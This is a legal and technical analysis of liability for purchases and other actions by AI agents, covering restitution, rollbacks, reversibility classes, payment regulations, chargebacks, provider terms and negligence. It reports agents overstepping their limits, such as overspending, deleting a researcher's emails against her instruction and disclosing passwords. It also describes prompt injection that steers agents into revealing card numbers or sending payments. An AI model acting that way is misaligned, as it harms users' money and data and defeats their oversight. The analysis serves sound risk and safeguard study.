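The value of tokens can also change before anyone returns them. Lobstar Wilde's tokens were worth about $441,000 when it gave them away, but the recipient reportedly got only $40,000 for them. A recipient who honestly believed the transfer was a gift could rely on change of position to argue for repaying only the smaller sum, but that defense would not be available to someone who recognized the error.

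### When a right to reverse is worth little

A claim for money is worth only what the debtor can pay. Suppose the chair seller accepts the company's $20,000 and then goes bankrupt with $100,000 in assets and $1 million in debts. Ordinary creditors get 10 cents on the dollar, so the company recovers only $2,000, even though no one disputes that it is owed $20,000.

The company would do better with a proprietary claim, which is a claim to a particular asset or to whatever the debtor exchanged it for, because such a claim would come ahead of the seller's ordinary creditors. Westdeutsche sought one by arguing that the council held the money on trust, although it wanted the trust only for the compound interest that would have come with it. The House of Lords rejected the argument and departed from *Sinclair v. Brougham*, a 1914 decision that had supported it. In Lord Goff's view, a bank that makes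 a commercial contract accepts the risk that the other side will go bankrupt, as other creditors do.

That reasoning applies less well to a company whose agent exceeded its limit, because nobody at the chair company decided to trust the seller with $20,000, whereas Westdeutsche had decided to pay Islington £2.5 million. But the seller's other creditors did not choose the agent and had nothing to do with its error, and every dollar that goes to the company first comes out of their share. The company should therefore probably rank equally with them unless the seller obtained the money by fraud.

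For small purchases, the cost of making a claim is the bigger obstacle. Even with an 80% chance of winning, a lawsuit over Geoffrey Fowler's $31.43 eggs would be worth about $25 to him, barely enough to cover the time spent on the forms. For such sums, a shop's return policy or the card company's dispute process matters more than the law of restitution.

### Software that undoes what an agent did

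Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose that the systems around an agent include ways to reverse its actions, which they call rollbacks. A rollback includes a mechanism for undoing an action and a way for people to request the reversal. Banks can already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies can take down posts. Chan and colleagues expect that such services will have to become easier to use and handle many more requests as agents spread.

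They also suggest that users could agree on rollbacks in advance. For example, two people might let their agents trade on the condition that the trade is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. The terms in *Quoine v B2C2* were almost the opposite, describing completed trades as irreversible. A rollback clause would spare the parties a dispute about what a programmer knew.

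Sellers have a reason to resist rollbacks, because demand is harder to predict if customers can undo orders at any time. Chan and colleagues note that governments could require rollbacks where the benefits are large enough. They suggest preventing or compensating for physical harm, for example from a robot that an agent controls, because no rollback can undo it. For goods, a sensible compromise would be a short pause before shipping large orders, while cancellation is still cheap.

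So far, developers seem to have put more work into letting agents act than into undoing their actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how agents use tools and 37 clearly showed records of agents' activity, but only two clearly showed recovery and only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. The paper selected sources with plenty of technical detail, so a lack of detail probably does not fully explain this gap, but companies may have recovery systems they do not describe publicly.

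An agent's memory can lead it to repeat a transaction that has been reversed. Suppose the chair company gets its refund, but its agent has saved a note that the office needs $20,000 worth of chairs. The agent may order them again next month. Erasing all its recent memory would not be safe either, because the agent may also repeat the order if it has no record of the first one. Someone has to correct the note and keep the record of the order. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on repairing it.

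### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to sort agents' actions by whether they can be undone. The paper's software checks each action before the agent carries it out and assigns it to one of five classes. The table adds an example of each class for an agent that buys office supplies.

| Class | Test | Suggested rule | Example |
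|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Reading a price list |
| R1, restorable | There is a record of the earlier state, the user can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private spreadsheet after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Ordering chairs that the buyer can cancel for $50 |
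| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Ordering chairs that the seller takes back only if it agrees |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Sending the customer list to a stranger |

Because a lawsuit is an outside process, the chair order belongs in R3 at best if the company's only protection is a legal right to rescind. A seller's written cancellation policy could move it to R2. The classes don't measure how much harm an action does, so an order that anyone can cancel for a fee may still be far too large for an agent to place without asking.

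Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, so they judged more than half of the tools that change anything to be irreversible. Only 18 were in R2. The standard has labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but none for an action that a user can reverse at a known cost.

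The researchers prepared these draft ratings with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen a change and who had the power to undo it. Both questions also arise under the rules on rescission.

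Their experiments on actual recovery are small but more convincing. In one, an agent edited a file and a person later changed another paragraph. Restoring the old file erased both changes in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. If both had changed the same line, it stopped without changing the file. Similarly, in a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime.

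The law protects later buyers for much the same reason. An AI purchasing system needs a similar safeguard, because restoring yesterday's order book to remove the chair order would also remove every order employees have placed since.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on details the agent may not be able to see. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text in a simple form, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a more elaborate editor. The same command can therefore be reversible on one employee's computer but not on another's.

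Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether a version of their system would have stopped real attacks. If an agent has already read data in a session, this version asks for approval before the agent sends information to a destination that is not on an approved list. They replayed records of 2,158 earlier runs by one AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs with a successful attack, they could identify the harmful action. Their system would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that asked before any change would have paused it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

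The result depends on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can reveal information in the address it requests. All 11 extra catches came from this choice. The replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the approval request. With between one and two approval requests per task, some users would probably start to click "approve" without reading.

### Deleted emails and disclosed passwords

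The law can do little to restore the emails that OpenClaw deleted from a Meta researcher's inbox in 2026. If they were still in a trash folder, she could restore them without going to court. If they were gone, a court could order a company that had a backup to hand it over, but no ruling can restore emails if no copy exists. Restitution would not help, because nobody received anything they could return.

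Damages would be a poor substitute because the researcher would have to prove what the emails were worth, and she might not remember what was in many of them. She could ask her correspondents for copies, but each would have to search for them, and her own notes and drafts would still be missing.

A disclosure is even harder to reverse because a backup does not help. Changing the passwords that the agent Cass gave to a caller would prevent further logins, but it would not make the caller forget what they had already read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify deliberately sending information to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the message.

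The Meta researcher was right to tell the agent to ask before taking an action of this kind. But her instruction was part of the conversation, and the agent did not follow it. A check that runs outside the AI model, like Waghmare and Sufi's, could have held the delete command until she approved it.

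## Payment rules and who bears the loss first

A company that has paid $20,000 for chairs it did not want will usually ask its bank for the money back before it goes to court. The bank considers whether the company authorized the payment, not whether the purchase binds the company. The rules on authorization depend on how the company paid.

A payment can be authorized even when the purchase was not. If the seller knew about the $2,000 limit, the order probably does not bind the company, but the bank may still count the payment as authorized because the company gave the agent its card. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a $40 kettle, and the agent pays with a card that the user's flatmate saved in the same browser. The purchase binds the user, but the flatmate never authorized the payment.

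Payment rules determine who goes without the disputed money while the parties argue. That person has to decide whether to sue, and hardly anyone will sue over $40, so whoever bears a small loss first usually never recovers it.

### Debit cards

Regulation E is the main US rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes it with an official commentary. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits the rule to accounts primarily for personal, family or household use, so it does not protect the chair company. It would protect a woman who works from home, gives an agent her debit card and tells it to buy one chair for up to $200. Suppose the agent buys ten chairs for $2,000.

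The regulation in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, defines a transfer as unauthorized if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. It makes an exception for transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exception to relatives and co-workers who spend more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" for their transfers until she tells the bank that they may no longer make any.

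The home worker bears the $2,000 even if the exception does not cover her software. Both the exception and the definition of an unauthorized transfer refer to a "person", which the regulation defines as a natural person or an organization. Software is neither. If only she and her software were involved, no person other than her initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorized. If the provider initiated it, the exception applies because the provider is an organization and she gave it the card.

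The flatmate is in a better position because they never gave their card to the user, the agent or the provider. Whoever initiated the payment for the kettle had no authority from the flatmate.

The exception made sense for co-workers, because the cardholder chose the colleague and the bank cannot know what the colleague was told to spend. It makes less sense if the bank can read a spending limit the user set, as some newer payment systems allow. But until the CFPB changes the rule, a user who withdraws an agent's permission should tell the bank as well as the provider.

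If a thief steals the card instead, the consumer's loss depends on how quickly she reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives the example of someone who learns on Monday that a thief has taken her debit card. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. Her liability is capped at $50 for the first two business days and at $500 overall, so she bears

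$50 + $450 = $500.

If she had told the bank by Wednesday, she would have lost only $50. Carelessness does not raise these caps, even if she wrote the PIN on the card. The law therefore protects her better against a thief who finds her PIN than against an agent that ignores a clear instruction.

Regulation E also gives her little help if the dispute is about the chairs themselves. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, a bank must investigate if a shop charges a debit card twice, but generally does not have to if the customer objects to the goods. Congress passed the underlying act in 1978, when shoppers could not yet pay with debit cards in stores.

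### Credit cards

The home worker would do better with a credit card, which Regulation Z covers. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats use of a card as unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether the user had that authority. But the commentary again makes cardholders liable when someone given the card and permission to use it spends too much, so she probably cannot call the purchase of ten chairs unauthorized.

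Geoffrey Fowler had a better argument against liability for the eggs Operator bought. The commentary on excess spending applies to someone who "grants authority to make credit transactions", and he had asked Operator only to search. If Operator had no authority at all, he would owe nothing, because another comment rules out liability for an online order that someone without authority places using only the card's details. The usual $50 cap alone would not have reduced the $31.43 charge. His bank could have replied that he gave Operator the logins to accounts where he had saved his cards.

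The two regulations also differ in their wording on fraud. If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into revealing a card number and a thief uses it, the payment is unauthorized under both. But if the hidden text makes the agent send the payment itself, the thief never obtains the card number. The commentary on Regulation E mentions only a person who *obtained* the means of access through fraud or robbery, while the commentary on Regulation Z adds a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" that way. When prompt injection makes the agent send a payment, the victim therefore has a stronger claim if the payment was by credit card.

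Regulation Z's second form of protection is the billing error procedure. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a consumer can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, she may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report her as late for doing so.

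Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm analysis, warns that consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice will present it as a problem of acceptance or delivery. The rule is narrower than that. Its official examples include "wrong quantity", which means a quantity other than the one agreed. If the home worker is bound to a contract for ten chairs and ten arrive, there is no error. To decide whether she is bound, the issuer would have to work out whether the agent had authority, which could be difficult for a court, let alone for a dispute department with 90 days. The commentary suggests checking the customer's past purchases and the delivery address, but ten chairs delivered to her own home would look like her own order.

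She may also raise against the card issuer any defense she has against the seller, such as that the purchase never bound her. The law governing the purchase can therefore affect what she owes the issuer. Regulation E has no equivalent rule. To use such a defense against the issuer, she must first try to settle with the seller, and she can withhold only what she has not yet paid. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in her state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase took place.

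Businesses get only part of this protection. The $50 cap applies to company credit cards too, although an issuer that provides ten or more cards for an organization's employees can agree on different terms with the organization. The billing error procedure and the right to raise the seller's faults apply only to consumers.

### Wires and other business payments

If the chair company pays by wire, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. In New York's version, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate) binds a customer to a payment order if the customer authorized it or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". So the bank could rely on apparent authority, much as a seller can.

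In practice, the bank seldom needs to prove that the customer authorized a payment order. Most business customers agree with their bank on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized". An agent with the company's login and code will pass the check whether the order is for $2,000 or $20,000.

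Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the company can still avoid the loss if it proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from certain people, including anyone to whom it ever gave payment duties and anyone who got into its payment systems. Even if software is not a person, the employee who connected the agent to the bank account is one, and "indirectly" is probably broad enough to cover that employee's part in the payment. If an outsider took control of the agent, the bank can argue that the outsider got into the company's systems. The exception seems better suited to a theft that started inside the bank.

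The company is much better protected if it gives the limit to the bank. The bank must also follow any written instruction that restricts which orders it accepts, unless the instruction conflicts with a written agreement or arrives too late to act on. If the company has told the bank in writing to reject wires above $2,000 that carry the agent's login, and the bank sends $20,000 anyway, the bank cannot rely on the security procedure. The limit can therefore decide the dispute with the bank, even though it has little effect on a seller when it is in a prompt.

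A bank that cannot enforce a payment order must refund the payment with interest. Under New York State Senate's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report*, the customer loses the interest if they do not use ordinary care to spot the problem and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days. Under New York State Senate's *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer's Account*, the customer loses the right to the refund itself if they do not object within a year of receiving notice of the payment. According to Commercial Division Blog, a New York court has held that a bank cannot shorten this one-year period by agreement.

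### How a chargeback moves the loss

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own dispute rules, which can protect cardholders more than the law does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* describes how a dispute usually moves the loss:

1. The cardholder disputes the charge, and the issuer, the bank that provided the card, credits the account.
2. The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, the seller's bank. This is the chargeback.
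3. The acquirer takes it from the seller.
4. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence that the cardholder authorized the purchase.

Online sellers are especially exposed to loss. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), purchases by agents are by default "card-not-present" transactions, the category for online and telephone orders, and liability does not shift away from the seller. The seller also has little evidence of what the user told the agent, though records from systems such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol could supply some.

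If the chair company wins a chargeback after delivery, it gets its $20,000 back and still has the chairs, while the seller has lost goods that cost it $15,000. The seller then has to sue for the price or ask for the chairs back. If the chairs come back unused, its loss falls to the $3,000 for transport. The chargeback doesn't settle whether the order was binding, so a court could still make the company pay.

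Goodwin adds that sellers with many chargebacks risk being penalized or losing their card processing. Such a seller may refund a customer whose claim is weak, or block agents altogether.

### What the card networks changed in 2026

On April 18, 2026, Visa released a framework for purchases made by agents (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Goodwin, a company that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records.

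*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This clause applies the tool theory, so the home worker would have to pay for the ten chairs, even though the same rules require the agent's provider to enforce her limit. But Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions in its system. She is not one of them, so the clause affects her mainly if her bank copies it into the card agreement. Even then, the agreement could not remove the $50 cap on her liability for use that Regulation Z counts as unauthorized.

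American Express has gone in the opposite direction. In early 2026 it promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Such a promise need not be expensive. If one purchase in 500 goes wrong and the average loss is $100, it costs

$100 ÷ 500 = $0.20

per purchase, which a network could pay from the fees it charges sellers. The cost would rise if users became careless with instructions because someone else paid for the errors, so the meaning of "erroneous" will matter a great deal.

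Mastercard offers companies a service called Agent Pay for Machines, in which software enforces spending limits. A $2,000 limit enforced this way would have stopped the chair order. Mastercard also promises "guaranteed settlement", which reassures sellers but doesn't help a buyer who wants to stop a payment.

Disputes have received less attention than payments. TinyFish reports that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guides contain a dispute code for an agent that misunderstood its user. A bank therefore has to treat the home worker's complaint as fraud or as a problem with the goods, although neither occurred. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, has warned that widespread errors by agents could overwhelm the dispute system, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*. Both reports of Chargebacks911's warnings rely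 on the company itself, which sells help with disputes and so has an interest in the problem looking large.

Regulators have so far mostly pointed out the problem. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the International Monetary Fund all pointed it out within ten weeks in 2026. Chargeflow, another company that sells dispute services, says that as of November no law in force in the United States, the EU or Britain was written for purchases by agents.

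### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Britain has kept almost the same rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. If the payer denies having consented, a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

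Unlike Regulation E, these rules have no general exception for people to whom the customer gave access. The bank can instead argue that a customer who handed over a password was grossly negligent, in which case the customer may bear the whole loss. That argument is weaker if the bank offers a way to connect agents.

The EU and Britain also require strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone, for many online payments. The approval generally has to be tied to a particular amount and payee, so if the company approved €2,000 for chairs, the agent could not use that approval to spend €20,000. Visa tested agent purchases in Europe in 2026 with passkeys, which let users log in without a password, and says that each payment was linked to a verified user's explicit instruction. An agent that pays weeks later under a standing permission is harder to fit into this system,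 because the user approved the arrangement and not the particular payment.

A less familiar rule may fit such agents better. A payer can claim a refund of an authorized payment within eight weeks if the payment went through the seller, as card payments do, and the authorization did not state the exact amount. The amount must also be more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. The drafters had in mind hotel and car rental charges, but an agent with a loose instruction and a saved card creates the same problem. The home worker could argue that $2,000 was far more than she had reason to expect. Larger businesses can agree with their banks to give up this right, along with several of the other protections.

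Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse, up to £85,000, many customers whom a fraudster tricked into sending a bank transfer. The rule does not cover an agent's honest mistake, and it is unclear whether tricking the agent counts as tricking the customer.

The EU plans to replace most of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but its main rules do not apply yet.

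The caps in this table apply only if a payment counts as unauthorized, and in the United States a payment by an agent that overspent usually does not.

| Payment | Most the customer bears | Time to object |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card, lost or stolen | $50 if the customer reports it within two business days of learning of it, otherwise $500 | 60 days after the statement, with no cap on transfers after that |
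| US consumer transfer with no lost or stolen card | Nothing | 60 days after the statement, with no cap on transfers after that |
| US credit card | $50, or nothing for online orders using only the card's details | 60 days after the statement for a billing error |
| US wire | Usually everything if the bank followed the security procedure, otherwise nothing | One year |
| EU payment | €50, without fraud or gross negligence | 13 months |
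| UK payment | £35, without fraud or gross negligence | 13 months |

### The chair order paid in five ways

Suppose the American chair company's agent orders the $20,000 worth of chairs on Monday, the seller ships them that afternoon, and the company discovers the order on Tuesday. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

| How the agent paid | Who is out of pocket on Tuesday | What happens if the company objects |
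|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The seller, which has shipped chairs that cost it $15,000 | The company refuses to pay, and the seller has to sue |
| Credit card | The card issuer, which pays the seller before the company pays its bill | The issuer may charge the payment back to the seller or insist that the company pay |
| Debit card | The company, by $20,000 | The bank may try a chargeback, but Regulation E does not require it to help a business |
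| Wire | The company, by $20,000 | The bank can ask for the money back, but the seller will usually have to agree |
| Stablecoin | The company, by $20,000 | The seller has to agree to a refund, or the company has to sue |

The order, the limit and the chairs are the same in all five rows, and so is the law on whether the company is bound. But the payment method changes who has to sue. After an invoice, the seller must sue to be paid, while after a wire, the company must sue to get its money back. If a lawsuit costs either side $8,000 in unrecoverable lawyers' fees, a seller with a $5,000 profit at stake may prefer to take its chairs back, while a company that has already paid may accept a partial refund.

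The results would be nearly the same for the home worker's $2,000 order. She could withhold the money during the dispute if she had used a credit card, but with a debit card the money would already have left her account, and her bank could invoke the exception for people she gave access to.

A buyer who pays in stablecoins has the least protection, because usually no bank or card network can reverse the transfer. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but they do this mainly for courts and the police, so they are unlikely to do it for the chair company, whose dispute is with an honest seller that filled an order. The company's best chance is to call the seller on Tuesday and ask it to recall the shipment.

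## Claims against providers and developers

When a human buyer exceeds their authority and the employer refuses to pay, the seller can usually claim its loss from the buyer. Under § 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who contracts on another's behalf impliedly promises the other side that they have the power to do so, a promise known as the warranty of authority. If the promise is false, the buyer owes damages, including the profit the seller expected.

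An agent who honestly but wrongly believes they have authority can still be liable to the other side. In the English case *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent sincerely believed he could grant a lease of twelve and a half years on a farm. The owner had not authorized one that long, and the agent's estate had to compensate the would-be tenant. Section 179 of the German Civil Code is milder, because an agent who did not know that they lacked authority owes only what the other side lost by relying on the contract.

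If the $20,000 chair order does not bind the company and the company returns the chairs, the seller loses $3,000 in transport costs and a $5,000 profit. A human agent would owe the seller that $8,000, but an AI agent has no assets, and nobody can sue it. If the order does bind the company, the seller loses nothing, but the company loses $15,000 and will want to recover it from someone. In both cases, the provider is the obvious party to sue.

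### Putting the provider in the agent's place

There is a good argument for making the provider give the warranty, since its software presented the order as the company's and its systems held the instruction, which the seller could not see. The warranty would also protect sellers from users who wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to ratify. If the $20,000 worth of memory chips fell in value to $16,000 and the buyer refused to ratify, the provider would owe the seller $4,000. The seller would end up with $20,000 in value whether prices rose or fell, as it would under a binding contract.

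*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior for strict liability for harm caused by AI agents, based on the rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongful acts. Manufacturers would bear much of the liability, hackers would be liable for security breaches, and a developer and a deployer could both count as principals and be jointly liable.

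The first argument against these claims rests on the wording of § 6.10, which applies to a person who purports to make the contract for someone else. That wording could cover a provider that places orders from its own computers, but it hardly fits one that only publishes software for users to run.

The warranty could also make the provider pay when a user merely regrets an order. The user could escape the contract by claiming that the order was unauthorized, and the seller would collect its profit from the provider. Neither the user nor the seller would have much reason to check whether the claim is true. An agent can also avoid the warranty under § 6.10 by giving notice that it makes none, and a provider could do so with one line of text in every order.

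A sensible compromise would impose the warranty only on providers that place orders themselves, and it would cover only limits their software could have enforced, such as a maximum price entered on a settings page. A provider should not have to guarantee to a seller that its software correctly interpreted what a user meant by "some office chairs".

### What the terms of service say

The user has a contract with the provider, but its terms usually make the user responsible for the agent's errors. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, tell people who use its agents: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." Users must also give suitable guidance on purchases, monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with their bank or payment provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may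 not "be error free or operate as you intended". Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service*, which cover one of its business products, make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising AI agents and for everything they do.

Anthropic's terms also exclude damages as far as the law allows. As a fallback, they cap its total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Suppose the home worker pays $20 a month for such a service and its agent buys ten $200 chairs instead of one. Even if she gets past the exclusion, she can recover at most

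6 × $20 = $120

of the $1,800 she spent on the nine extra chairs.

These terms are typical. Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept defined duties to their users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four providers shifted risk to the user and accepted no duty of loyalty, and paying for a better plan made no real difference. None expressly disclaimed an agency relationship with the user in these terms, but OpenAI did in its business agreement.

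Shops are writing similar terms. According to eMarketer's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*, Target treats purchases by an agent a customer connected to their account as "transactions authorized by you", even if the agent buys the wrong item. A customer whose agent makes a mistake at Target may therefore owe the shop the price and have no claim against the provider.

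Courts may not enforce all of these terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms placing all responsibility on users could be unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to uphold. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops businesses from excluding their basic duties to consumers, such as performing a service with reasonable care and skill. The chair company would get less protection, because courts expect businesses to read what they sign. English courts can still strike down unreasonable exclusions in a supplier's standard terms.

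The company's best argument is that the provider broke a specific promise. If the product has a box labeled "maximum spend" and the agent spent $20,000 after the company entered $2,000, the product did not work as labeled. A general warning that agents make mistakes is a weak defense to that claim, but a much stronger one if the company only typed the limit into a chat.

The provider's terms do not limit the seller's claim, because the seller never agreed to them, but they can still determine who finally pays. Anthropic's terms require the user to indemnify it (cover its losses) for claims that arise from the agent's actions. If the chair company had agreed to a similar clause and the seller won $8,000 from the provider, the provider could demand that amount from the company. The company would then pay for an order that did not bind it, although it would still be better off than if it had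 to keep the chairs. The provider would bear the loss itself only if a court refused to enforce the indemnity or the company could not pay.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

Without a contract, the seller could try to sue the provider for negligence. It would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, was careless and caused its loss. The main obstacle is the duty of care. Courts readily impose a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but they are much slower to impose one for purely financial loss, because a single careless act can cause a long chain of people to lose money. If a chair order is cancelled, the seller loses money, then its manufacturer, then the manufacturer's timber supplier. Similarly, the basic negligence rule in German law protects life, health and property, but not a person's wealth in general.

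The main English exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the agency's clients could pay its debts, relied on the favorable answer and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords held that a person who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to someone who relies on it, even if the only loss is financial. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

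A provider that signs machine-readable mandates is in a similar position to the bank. If its software overstates the company's limit without the company seeing it, the company may not be bound, but the provider has made a false statement to the seller, who was meant to rely on it. This seems to be the seller's strongest negligence claim. The provider could probably defeat it with a clear disclaimer, though a mandate would be of little use to sellers if no one were liable for errors in it.

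### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

Few claims against AI providers and developers have reached a court. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the UKJT's earlier statements. Whittaker sat on the expert group that supported the drafters.

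On contract, the statement concludes that AI poses no special difficulty and that the parties may divide the risk as they like. This describes the law correctly, but the freedom to divide risk mostly helps companies that can negotiate, because a user who clicks "I agree" accepts the division the provider has chosen.

The drafters see no conceptual reason why the ordinary rules of negligence cannot apply to AI. They think a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, will usually not be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test properly. A company that sells a shopping agent is therefore more likely to be liable than the company whose model it licenses. Where one company does both, as OpenAI did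 with Operator, it would struggle to argue that shopping was an unforeseeable use.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights the conclusion that software updates could support a finding that an application developer has assumed a duty of care. This could matter if an agent stayed within its spending limits for a year and began exceeding them after an update. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the earlier draft treated the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss. The steps may be the same, but a claimant who has lost only money will find it harder to establish a duty.

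The statement rejects vicarious liability for what an AI system does, because AI cannot itself commit a wrong. Without legislation, English courts would therefore have trouble adopting Lior's analogy between AI systems and employees.

An oversized order can also have several causes, such as a weak model, a missing check in the application and an instruction that an outsider planted on a web page. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final version of the statement would let courts ask whether each careless party "materially contributed" to the damage when no single contribution was enough to cause it. The user's own carelessness can reduce the award. The statement's example, quoted by Pinsent Masons, is a user "failing to intervene when errors first emerged". If the chair company had seen its agent spend $4,000 the month before and done nothing, a court could reduce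 its damages.

The statement does not cover deliberate harm, the use of AI by public authorities or the formation of contracts by AI. It therefore does not settle whether the $20,000 order binds the company. That question has to be answered first, because the answer determines whether the company or the seller has suffered the loss.

### Product liability and the new EU directive

Product liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the producer was careless. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT thinks the existing English statute typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a smart fridge. But if the fridge orders forty cartons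 of milk, the owner has lost only money, which the statute doesn't cover because it compensates injury and damage to property. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes.

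| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Orders $20,000 of chairs for a company | No, because the loss is purely financial and the victim is a company |
| Orders nine extra chairs for a home worker | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Turns on an oven and causes a kitchen fire at home | Yes, for injuries and damaged belongings |
| Deletes private photographs that have no backup | Yes, for the resulting loss |
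| Deletes a researcher's work emails | No, because the data is professional |
| Gives a stranger a private password | Not for the disclosure itself |

The directive thus helps with some of the harm that a refund cannot reverse, but does almost nothing about unwanted purchases. Claims over deleted data may also be small, because an owner who can restore the photographs from a free backup may have no financial loss to compensate. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity, which could exclude some agents that people run on their own computers.

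### Developers as "shadow principals"

Agency law mostly deals with one person who gives instructions and another who carries them out. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that this leaves out the developer. A developer decides how the agent behaves before anyone uses it, and its influence continues while the agent acts on the user's behalf. Lee calls this influence "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete". Lee thinks agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with it, and that the developer's hidden role undermines the law's aims. Lee proposes adapting the existing tools of agency law.

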